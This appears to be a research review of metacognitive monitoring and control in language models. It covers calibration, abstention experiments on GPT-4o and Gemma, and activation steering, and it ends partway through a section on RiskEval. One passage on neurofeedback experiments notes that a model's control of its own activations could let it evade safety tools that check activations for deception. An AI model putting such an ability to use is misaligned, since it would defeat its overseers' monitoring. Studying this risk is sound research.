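# Metacognitive Monitoring and Metacognitive Control in Language Models

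## Monitoring and control: the distinction and how it is tested in language models

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and psychologists divide it into two parts. Monitoring means assessing one's own cognitive performance, for example judging how likely an answer is to be right. Control means changing what one does next based on that assessment. A student who doubts an exam answer is monitoring, and exercises control by then leaving the answer blank, working it again or asking for help.

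When language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are asked how sure they are of an answer, their replies often help predict whether the answer is right. Researchers disagree about whether this assessment also changes what a model does next. Some think models act on their confidence. Others think that models report doubt but carry on regardless, that they mostly fail to notice their errors, or that their apparent estimates of an answer's chances express commitment to it instead. The disagreement matters for how much supervision models need, because if a model submits work it is only 40% sure of, someone else has to decide whether to withhold it. Good tests of metacognition are scarce. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, lists metacognition as one of ten cognitive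 faculties and among those that existing benchmarks cover poorly.

### The object level and the meta level

The usual terms come from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a theoretical chapter about how people manage their own memory. *Metamemory* splits cognition into two levels. The object level does the task, such as learning a word pair or retrieving a name. The meta level holds a model of the object level that tracks how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, which updates the model. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops something at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking.

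A student preparing for an exam first decides how well each item has to be learned. While studying, the student judges how well they have learned the current item, which psychologists call a judgment of learning, and compares that judgment with the goal. The student studies longer or tries another method until the judgment reaches the goal, then moves on.

Control does not itself return information about the system it acts on, so it needs monitoring to be useful, whereas monitoring does not need control. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. They also describe the opposite, a mechanism that issues commands but receives no feedback.

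Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as behaviour to explain, examining what the reports capture accurately and what they distort rather than accepting them as true. A distorted report can still affect what the person does. Researchers can take the same approach to language models, studying a model's stated confidence without first deciding whether the model has any real access to its own workings.

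### How the two come apart in people

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) introduced an experimental design that researchers have since used to study language models. In the first of two studies, 71 University of Haifa students took a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. The second time, they could skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a skipped question cost nothing. A wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten.

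The design separately measures what a person knows, how well they judge what they know, and how they act on that judgment. Koriat and Goldsmith measured the relationships among these with gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Among students who had to produce their own answers, gamma was 0.87 between confidence and correctness, and 0.97 between confidence and the decision to volunteer an answer. Among students who chose from five options, the values were 0.68 and 0.93. Both groups relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified. A simple rule, in which each person volunteers any answer that meets their personal confidence threshold, reproduced 92% of the decisions.

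Students set a higher confidence threshold for answering when the penalty for errors was larger. Suppose a right answer gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L*, and a skipped question scores zero. Answering with a probability *p* of being right then raises the expected score when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* is above zero, that is, when *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). The break-even point is 0.50 for the small penalty and 10/11, or about 0.91, for the large one. The students' estimated thresholds averaged 0.61 and 0.84, so the shift was in the right direction but somewhat too small. Skipping also improved the accuracy of the answers they gave. Students producing their own answers were right 47% of the time when forced to answer everything. When they could skip questions, 76% of the answers they gave were right under the small penalty and 88% under the large one, though they withheld some correct answers along with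 the wrong ones.

The second study used deceptive questions to impair monitoring while leaving control largely unchanged. Thirty students answered a mixture of ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. The gamma between confidence and correctness was 0.90 on the ordinary questions but only 0.26 on the deceptive ones. The gamma between confidence and volunteering fell only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.88, and the thresholds were about the same. The students still used confidence to decide which answers to volunteer, even though it was now a poor guide to correctness, and only 21% of their volunteered answers were right, against 75% for the ordinary questions. Deceptive questions are also harder, which might have explained the gap, so Koriat and Goldsmith assembled a set of non-deceptive questions with the same low success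 rate under forced answering. On those, 63% of volunteered answers were still right.

In experiments from 1988, which Nelson and Narens summarise, Nelson and Leonesio let people decide how long to study each item. People spent longer on the items they had judged harder in advance, though the correlation was far from perfect. Participants told to favour accuracy over speed spent up to ten seconds more per item, mostly on the difficult ones, but remembered barely more. Nelson and Leonesio called this the "labor-in-vain effect". In one experiment, participants were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it, and they later recalled 49%.

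There are two possible explanations for that last number. People may have known they had not mastered the items and stopped anyway, which would be a failure of control, or they may have wrongly felt sure, which would be a failure of monitoring. Nelson and Narens give a reason to take the second explanation seriously. People judging an item right after studying it may be relying on a copy in short-term memory that will be gone by the time of the test. Controlling one's own study time can still help. *On the effectiveness of self-paced learning* (Tullis and Benjamin, 2011) found that people who paced their own study of a word list did better on a later recognition test than people who could not, even when total study time was equal.

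All of these studies observe judgments and choices together. In *Evidence That Judgments of Learning Are Causally Related to Study Choice* (2008), Metcalfe and Finn tested whether judgments affect choices by making judgments differ from actual memory. Some word pairs appeared once in the first round of study and three times in the second, while others appeared three times and then once. By the end, people remembered both sets about equally well, but they gave lower judgments of learning to the pairs that had first appeared only once. They then followed these mistaken judgments when choosing what to restudy. In another experiment, people made their judgments after a delay, and the bias disappeared from both their judgments and their choices.

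This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a difference in actual memory cannot account for the choices. But Metcalfe and Finn changed the history of each item rather than manipulating the judgment directly, so a lingering sense of having struggled with a pair in the first round could have influenced the judgment and the choice separately.

The same judgment can also reasonably lead to different actions. According to an older theory of study time, people work on whatever is furthest from learned until they have learned it. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) argue that this theory cannot account for newer data and propose instead that people favour material just beyond what they have mastered. Someone who studies this way skips both the easy items and the hopeless ones. A researcher who expected lower judgments always to lead to more study would find a weak correlation between judgments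 and study time, and might wrongly conclude that the person was ignoring the judgments.

### Signals and acts in a language model

To apply the scheme to a model, a researcher has to choose what counts as monitoring and what counts as control. At the object level, the model answers a question, writes code or works through a proof. The meta level needs no separate component, since the same network usually produces the answer, the confidence and the decision about what to do next.

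Researchers mostly measure monitoring with two signals, verbal confidence and log-probability confidence. Verbal confidence is the certainty the model states, in words or as a number, when asked. Because this statement is generated text, the wording of the request can change it. Log-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answer tokens. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to add up to one. Confidence in free-text answers is harder to measure. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so long answers seem doubtful merely because they are long. Paraphrases also split the total. For example, a model might assign 0.5 to "Paris" and 0.4 to "It is Paris", and neither figure shows the combined 0.9 for the same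 city.

Metacognitive control covers what a model can do other than give its first answer. It can abstain, either by declining to answer or by withdrawing an answer it has already given. It can also revise the answer, start over, look something up with a tool, or defer by passing the question to another model or a person. Some of these decisions come before an answer and some after it, and a model might be good at one kind and poor at the other. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) directly adapts Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure. After each answer, the model responds to one prompt by keeping or withdrawing the answer, and to another by saying whether it would bet on it.

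The test is less informative when adapted for language models. The students in Haifa stood to win or lose money, but for a model the penalty is usually just a sentence in the prompt. A model that disregards the penalty may have misjudged its answer, or it may give that sentence no weight. Asking a model whether to keep or withdraw an answer can also hint that the answer is wrong, since people usually ask "are you sure?" when they doubt an answer.

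Researchers also disagree about how much of this counts as metacognition. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) finds no settled definition and notes that papers often apply the word to any case of a model reflecting on its output and revising it. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) argues for a stricter use, in which monitoring is metacognitive only when what it tracks is available for later evaluation or control. In this account, an intermediate product, such as a reasoning trace or an uncertainty estimate, becomes a signal *z*, and a policy π maps the signal to an action *a*.

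The condition matters most for log-probability confidence, because a researcher can use those probabilities to predict the model's mistakes whether or not the model uses them itself. Verbal confidence, once written, becomes part of the input for the rest of the model's response, so it is at least available to the model. But availability does not guarantee use, and the disputes about models are mostly over whether they use such signals.

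### Measuring confidence and measuring withdrawal

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so with perfect calibration, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Koriat and Goldsmith's students had calibration errors of 0.13 in the first study and 0.26 on the deceptive questions.

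Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1. The measure comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that measures separately how well someone can tell two things apart and how willing they are to say "yes". *No Special K!* (2007) applied the theory to the decision to volunteer or withhold an answer, using questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, and varying the penalty for errors.

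A system can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers, and it can discriminate without being well calibrated. If a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold keeps every answer or discards every answer. If a model reports 41% confidence in every right answer and 40% in every wrong one, its calibration is poor, but a threshold between the two numbers removes every error. Control therefore depends above all on discrimination. Calibration matters for choosing the threshold. The break-even figure of 0.91 from the shekel experiment, for example, is not a reliable threshold for a system whose answers at 91% confidence are not right 91% of the time.

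Neither measure looks at what the system does. For that Cacioli, who tested 20 models this way, uses the withdraw delta, the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right ones:

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

Three hypothetical systems each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. System A reports useful confidence but withdraws no answers. System B withdraws 40% of its answers at random, which on average removes 16 wrong ones and 24 right ones. System C withdraws 30 of the 40 wrong answers and 6 of the 60 right ones.

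| System | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Answers kept | Accuracy on kept answers | Withdraw delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 60 right, 40 wrong | 60% | 0 |
| B | 16 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 36 right, 24 wrong | 60% | 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 |
| C | 30 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 54 right, 10 wrong | 84% | 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 |

B looks cautious, but the answers it keeps are no more reliable than A's, and it has discarded 24 correct ones. A's fault is easier to fix, because a few lines of code could drop its low-confidence answers. The delta alone does not distinguish A from a system that also withdrew nothing but whose confidence was uninformative, since both would score zero. Showing that A monitors without controlling therefore requires a separate measurement of its confidence.

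The delta also doesn't show whether a system withdraws enough answers. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one and a withdrawn answer scores zero, then A scores 20, B scores 12 and C scores 44. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises to ten points, C scores −46 and would do better to withdraw every answer. C still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but its threshold for withdrawing no longer suits the penalty.

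Comparisons with the human figures also need care, because the same behaviour can produce a gamma of 0.93 and a withdraw delta of 0.65. If C's choice to keep or withdraw is treated as a crude two-level confidence rating, its AUROC is (1 + Δ)/2, or about 0.83. Gamma for the same choices is 0.93 because it leaves out ties, and a two-way choice produces many.

### Three claims about confidence

Papers on model confidence tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The most modest claim is that a model's confidence predicts its accuracy. To test this, researchers grade each answer against an answer key and use a calibration measure or AUROC to compare the model's confidence scores with the results. This tests only monitoring, and system A would pass.

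A further claim is that confidence predicts whether a system volunteers or withdraws an answer. To test this, the researcher compares the system's confidence in each answer with its decision about that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. On the deceptive questions, people's confidence barely predicted their accuracy but still predicted which answers they volunteered. A model could likewise withdraw exactly the answers it doubts, even though its doubts are a poor guide to which answers are incorrect. Its withdraw delta would then be near zero, and a researcher who looked only at the delta would mistake this failure of monitoring for a failure of control.

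The hardest claim to establish is that changing a model's confidence changes what it does. Even a strong correlation between the two is not enough, because the question itself could drive both. Suppose training has taught a model to write low confidence numbers for obscure topics and, separately, to decline questions about them. Its confidence would predict its abstentions very well, but changing its confidence would not affect them. The order of the prompts also matters, because a model that writes "30%" and then decides in the same conversation whether to withdraw may simply be staying consistent with that number. Collecting the confidence and the decision in separate conversations rules out this explanation, but not the influence of habits learned in training.

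Researchers can test the causal claim only indirectly in people, as Metcalfe and Finn did, but they can test it more directly in models. In activation steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and observes how its behaviour changes. If a direction that lowers confidence also makes the model abstain more on the same questions, with its underlying answers unchanged, the result supports the causal claim. However, the direction might change the model's willingness to answer without doing so through confidence, so the experimenter has to show that it does not simply make the model refuse more. Influence can also run the other way, since there is some evidence that committing to an answer affects the confidence a model then reports.

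## The view that models act on their confidence

Researchers who hold this view think that a model withholds an answer partly because its confidence in the answer is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which reports experiments run largely at Google DeepMind. They divide abstention into two stages. The model first forms an answer and a level of confidence in it, then compares that confidence with a threshold and answers if it is high enough. If they are right, changing either the confidence or the threshold should change how often the model abstains, and the study tries both.

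All four phases of the study use SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, which the researchers converted to four-option multiple choice. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all released in 2024 or 2025 and well behind the leading models of December 2026. They prompted the models to give only an option number, so the results concern factual recall without written reasoning.

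### Confidence without the option to abstain

In Phase 1 each model answered 1,000 questions and could not skip any. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded its log-probability confidence in each chosen option and corrected it, because the raw probabilities were far too high. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They chose the constant that gave the best calibration on a separate set of 1,000 questions, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for the extremely overconfident DeepSeek. If a question had only two options and their raw scores differed by 4.1, GPT-4o's constant would lower the leading option's probability from 98% to 73%.

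On the test questions, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.746 for GPT-4o and between 0.63 and 0.70 for the other models. Kumaran and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o alongside the calibration results, but don't explain the difference. The calculations below use 0.746, which comes from the same questions that GPT-4o could later skip.

In a separate request, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60.

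The researchers use the confidence figures from Phase 1 to predict whether the models later abstain. The models gave these figures in separate conversations, before any mention of abstaining, so a match between low confidence and later abstention cannot be explained by a model staying consistent with a number it had already written in the same conversation.

### Free abstention

Phase 2 repeated the 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, along with the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

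To find out what predicted these abstentions, the researchers used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of predictors into a probability:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

When abstention was predicted from confidence alone, the weight on GPT-4o's confidence was −4.87, so near the middle of the curve, ten more points of confidence lower the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Kumaran and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's implicit threshold, the confidence at which it abstains half the time, at about 77%, using a fit that also includes question difficulty. Their coefficients for the fit with confidence alone give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Adding a minor second predictor should not move the threshold that far, so its exact position is doubtful.

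The comparison with rival explanations, such as a learned habit of declining certain topics, is stronger. The researchers measured three other things about each question:

- its difficulty, from 20 runs of GPT-4o with the options shuffled;
- how closely text retrieved from Wikipedia matched it;
- its topic and wording, summarised in ten numbers computed by a separate language model.

In a regression with all the predictors on a common scale, confidence had an effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor. The other three models showed broadly the same pattern, although difficulty also mattered for Gemma.

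These controls are coarse. The ten numbers capture only 23% of the variation in the original description of topic and wording, and the Wikipedia search found nothing for about a third of the questions. The controls could therefore miss a learned habit of declining some narrow type of question. Confidence also leaves much of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained. On a measure of fit where 0 means predicting no better than the average abstention rate and 1 means predicting perfectly, confidence alone scored 0.106 and all the predictors together scored 0.139.

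Adding verbal confidence to log-probability confidence and the controls further improved the predictions in all four models, raising the fit for GPT-4o from 0.153 to 0.215. This is surprising because verbal confidence hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith similarly found that people answering deceptive questions kept following their confidence after it had stopped being a good guide. Kumaran and colleagues take the improvement from verbal confidence as a sign that abstention draws on a self-evaluation separate from the probabilities of the options, though Kumaran's later work treats verbal confidence more as commitment to an answer.

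#### How well the abstentions were chosen

GPT-4o answered 43.4% of the questions and withheld its answers to the rest, but accuracy on the answers it gave rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Since 63.7% of its answers to the full set were correct, an ideal selector that gave the same number of answers would have made no errors. It could also have reached 100% accuracy by withholding only the 36.3% that were wrong.

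GPT-4o could have made better choices by following its Phase 1 confidence. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.746 implies that a program keeping the 43.4% of answers with the highest confidence would have been right on about 82% of them. Some of the shortfall from 100% therefore comes from weak monitoring, but the gap between the actual 69% and 82% arises somewhere between the confidence and the decision.

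The other models also selected poorly. The withdraw deltas in the table are estimates that treat each model's Phase 1 answers as the ones it would have given in Phase 2. That is only roughly true, since GPT-4o's preferred option changed on 18% of questions.

| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Abstention rate | Accuracy on answers given | Implicit threshold | Approximate withdraw delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
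| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% | 0.14 |

The accuracies on answers given are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers. For Gemma and Qwen, Kumaran and colleagues report 60.5% and 73.1%, slightly higher than the accuracies calculated from those shares.

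The usefulness of such abstention depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses *L*, GPT-4o scores 63.7 − 36.3*L* per hundred questions by answering everything and 30.0 − 13.4*L* by abstaining as it did. Its abstentions raise its score only when *L* is above about 1.5, and above about 2.2 it would score higher still by answering nothing. The prompt set no penalty, so GPT-4o was not failing at its assigned task, but its policy helps only within a narrow range of penalties.

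GPT-4o's decision to abstain can be noisy and still depend on its confidence, and the regressions suggest that it does. But the dependence is too loose for a user to assume that GPT-4o has high confidence in the answers it gives.

### Steering Gemma 3 27B

In Phase 3 the researchers tested the causal claim by intervening on the model. They used Gemma because activation steering requires access to a model's internals, which OpenAI does not provide for GPT-4o.

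They began with questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it was free to abstain. For each question, they computed a margin, the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability of the abstention option. They took 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, balanced so that neither group favoured a particular option number. They averaged Gemma's activations at the last token of the prompt within each group, then subtracted the small-margin average from the large-margin average. Adding the resulting direction to Gemma's activations should raise its confidence, and subtracting the direction should lower it.

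On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, its abstention rate was 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Steering changed the activations by at most 6% of their typical size at each layer. This is much better evidence of causation than a correlation, because the questions stayed the same and only the activations changed.

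It is less clear whether the direction represents confidence in the answer or willingness to answer regardless of confidence, because the large-margin and small-margin groups differ in both. The abstention option was available when the researchers recorded the activations. In the large-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstention had 0.12. In the small-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma had come close to abstaining.

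Kumaran and colleagues argue that a steering vector should come from the setting where it will be used, since that is where any confidence signal affects the decision. They also chose only questions that Gemma answered correctly for both groups, so their vector does not simply contrast answering with abstaining or right answers with wrong ones. However, the activations could still reflect a leaning towards abstention that Gemma did not act on.

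Accuracy offers a partial check on whether steering changed Gemma's confidence or only its general willingness to answer. If only willingness changed, the extra answers should be about as accurate as the rest, whereas moving Gemma along a useful scale of confidence should make them noticeably less accurate. Between the two extremes of steering, the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra answers were therefore right about 51% of the time, a real but small difference. Under the same normal-curve assumption as before, moving a cut-off along Gemma's Phase 1 confidence would have changed accuracy by roughly twice as much. Steering may well have changed both confidence and willingness, but this check is inconclusive because Gemma's confidence was such a weak guide to correctness (AUROC 0.63).

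#### The mediation analysis

Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate the two explanations. This method estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through a measured intermediate quantity. They multiplied steering's effect on this quantity by the quantity's effect on abstention, and compared the product with steering's total effect on abstention.

One intermediate quantity was the shift in confidence:

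*M*₁ = change in the best answer's probability − change in the abstention option's probability

Steering could also change Gemma's policy, meaning how likely it was to abstain at a given level of confidence. The total effect of steering was −0.82 on the logistic scale. The path through confidence accounted for −0.55 (67% of the total) and the path through policy for −0.22 (26%), with a direct effect of −0.32 remaining. These three effects add up to more than the total because effects on a logistic scale are not simply additive, so the percentages should not be read as parts of a whole. The percentage for confidence stayed near 70% when the researchers controlled for question difficulty.

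The analysis assumes that steering changes confidence before confidence changes abstention, and that nothing unmeasured affects both the intermediate quantities and the decision. The researchers controlled the steering, so the fall in abstention from 66.5% to 7.0% can be attributed to it without these assumptions. The 67% figure does depend on them, because the researchers did not control confidence separately from everything else that steering altered.

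A more basic problem with the definition of *M*₁ is that a greater tendency to abstain regardless of confidence would produce the same value as a loss of confidence in the answer. In this experiment Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstention was more probable than the best answer. *M*₁ is the change in the gap between those two probabilities. Without steering, the averages were 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstention, a gap of 0.12. If steering moves a question from those values to 0.30 and 0.33, *M*₁ is −0.15, the gap becomes −0.03, and Gemma abstains. Such a tendency would also lower the answer's probability automatically, because the options' probabilities have to add up to one.

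Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence recorded in Phase 4, when the model could abstain, already reflected the instruction about when to abstain. They called this confidence "post-decisional", so they used Phase 1 confidence to explain behaviour in Phase 4. The mediation analysis, however, relies on probabilities recorded when the model could abstain, so the same problem may affect it.

A cleaner test would build the steering vector from Phase 1 activations, when Gemma had no option to abstain, and check that it leaves unrelated refusals unchanged. A simple linear predictor could recover much of Gemma's log-probability confidence, and some of its verbal confidence, from its activations just before it answered in Phase 1. The activations also predicted which questions Gemma would later skip, with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers had removed what both confidence measures could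 explain. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what this extra information is. It could be a fuller form of confidence, or a general caution about certain questions. It does not seem to be hidden knowledge of whether the answer is right, because the part of the activations that predicted correctness did not improve the prediction of abstention.

### Instructed thresholds

Phase 4 altered the threshold instead of the confidence. The researchers prompted the model to judge silently, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be right. It was to answer if that number was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

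GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and at any threshold it abstained more often on questions where its Phase 1 confidence had been low. Adding confidence to a regression that included the threshold raised the fit from 0.105 to 0.241. Confidence and threshold had effects of similar size, 1.09 and 1.03 on a common scale. As the two-stage account predicts, confidence measured before GPT-4o received the instruction still helped determine how it responded to it.

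The fitted regression gives an indifference threshold *T**, the instructed threshold at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer and to abstain:

*T** = scale × confidence + shift = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's indifference threshold is 144 − 97.6, or about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so its threshold would be 80%. GPT-4o is much more cautious. If it is told to answer whenever it is more than 60% confident, it will usually abstain on a question where its measured confidence is 80%.

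The scale is the number of points the instructed threshold must rise to offset one extra point of confidence. The shift raises or lowers the whole line, and a negative shift means more abstention at every level of confidence. GPT-4o has a large scale and a very negative shift. Its indifference threshold, the instructed threshold at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain, is only 82% at 100% confidence and falls to zero at 54% confidence. Below 54% confidence, under the fitted rule, GPT-4o abstains more often than not even when the instructed threshold is zero.

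The change from answering to abstaining is also gradual. The probability of abstaining is σ((*T* − *T**)/31), where *T* is the instructed threshold and *T** is the threshold at which the model abstains half the time. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstains about 18% of the time under a threshold of 0% and about 75% of the time under a threshold of 80%. Each ten-point increase in the threshold raised accuracy on the questions it still answered by only about 1.1 points.

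| Model | Scale | Shift | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |

The last column leaves out a term for question difficulty, which amounts to assuming the hardest possible question, and this makes DeepSeek appear close to ideal. At average difficulty, DeepSeek's indifference threshold rises to about 96%, so it answers more readily than the instruction allows. The same correction raises Gemma's threshold to about 62% and changes the other two models' thresholds by only a few points.

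Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models differ because each has learned to weigh errors against needless abstentions differently. The units of measurement could also contribute. The models are told to estimate their confidence silently, so the regression uses log-probability confidence instead, after temperature scaling that squeezes GPT-4o's probabilities towards the middle. If GPT-4o's decisions depend on a less compressed signal, one point of measured confidence would correspond to more than one point of that signal, and the scale would exceed 1 even if GPT-4o did not give its confidence too much weight.

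#### Models that rarely abstained

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis. It abstained on only about 40 of 1,000 questions (4%) in Phase 2, which left little to model. Its omission still limits the conclusion, because the model answered 96% of hard questions after a warning to be careful, and that is poor evidence that doubt leads to restraint. The finding that confidence predicted abstention "in every case" covers only the four models that abstained often enough to study.

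Gemma came close to being a second exception. Under GPT-4o's Phase 4 prompt, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They selected the wording only for its effect on abstention, so the selection did not guarantee that confidence would matter. Thirteen of the 20 paraphrases produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so the effect did not depend on one particular wording. But Gemma's results show what it can do under a suitable prompt, and a user who wrote the original prompt would have seen almost no control. Experiments in which models barely respond to stated penalties for errors raise the same problem.

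### Control over internal activations

Some researchers use "metacognitive control" to mean a model's ability to change its own internal activations, which has little to do with withholding an answer. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report and change their activations. They borrowed the method from neurofeedback, in which a person watches a live score computed from their brain activity and tries to change it.

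The researchers chose a direction in a model's activations and labelled each of a series of sentences 0 or 1, depending on whether the activations it produced fell below or above the median along that direction. They showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences and gave it one of three tasks. In the reporting task, the model had to label a new sentence. In the explicit control task, it had to write a sentence that would produce activations matching a given label. In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its activations while processing it.

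The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their reports became more accurate with more examples and were most accurate for a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour, but they were still much less accurate than the activations would have allowed. The models could also shift their activations in the requested direction, much more when they wrote the sentence themselves than when the researchers supplied it. Control was selective for directions that account for much of the variation in the activations, but not for minor ones. From this, Li and colleagues estimate that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 dimensions, a small fraction of the thousands in the models' activations.

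This differs from the control that Kumaran and colleagues studied. In the abstention experiments, a model's assessment of its answer is supposed to affect whether it gives that answer. In the neurofeedback experiments, the model tries to move its activations towards a target set by the experimenter, and there is no answer to assess or withhold. A model could be good at this and still submit every answer it considered unlikely to be correct, or it could abstain sensibly without being able to adjust its activations on request. Li and colleagues were interested in this ability mainly because it might let a model evade safety tools that check its activations for signs of deception.

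Later work has also questioned whether the models were using any access to their own activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, point out that a model shown kind sentences labelled 1 and cruel ones labelled 0 can just write another kind sentence. Even when the sentence is supplied, the model's activations might reflect the one it was preparing to write. They had four Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with only a numerical score as feedback and no explanation of how it was computed. The scores or the models' own descriptions of the sentence moved in the intended direction in 45 of 120 settings, but the effects were small and varied between models and datasets. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for genuine access when models report on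 their internal states, because changing a model's internal state without changing the text also changed its reports.

Newer models do only a little better at control. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with the text held fixed and found no control in seven of them. The other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, produced shifts of at most two points on a 100-point scale.

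## The view that models report doubt but do not act on it

Some researchers accept that models can often estimate accurately how likely they are to be right, but think these estimates have little effect on whether they answer. A model may report 60% confidence and still answer when only near certainty would justify answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RiskEval, which raises the penalty for wrong answers and records whether models abstain more.

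In RiskEval a right answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −λ and abstaining scores 0. By the break-even rule from the shekel experiment, a model whose chance of being right is *c* should therefore answer only when

*c* ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% for a penalty of 1, 90.9% for a penalty of 10 and 99.0% for a penalty of 100. With a penalty of 10, a model that is 85% sure should abstain even though it is probably right, because answering has an expected score of 0.85 − 0.15 × 10, or −0.65.

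### How models responded to the penalty

Wang and colleagues tested ten models released in 2025, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties of up to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). For HLE and GSM8K, they used 128 questions at each penalty. The prompt stated the scoring rule but left the model to work out the threshold. It asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence.

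In RiskEval, abstention rates stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. By contrast, GPT-4o abstained more when Kumaran and colleagues raised its instructed threshold. Verbal confidence in RiskEval also stayed about the same, as it should, because a larger penalty does not change how likely an answer is to be right. Greater confidence therefore does not explain why the models kept answering.

GPT-5 mini sometimes abstained on HLE, but the penalty had little influence on how often. Its score is too high for a model that answered every question and got so few right, and its accuracy figures imply that it left at least a sixth of the questions unanswered.

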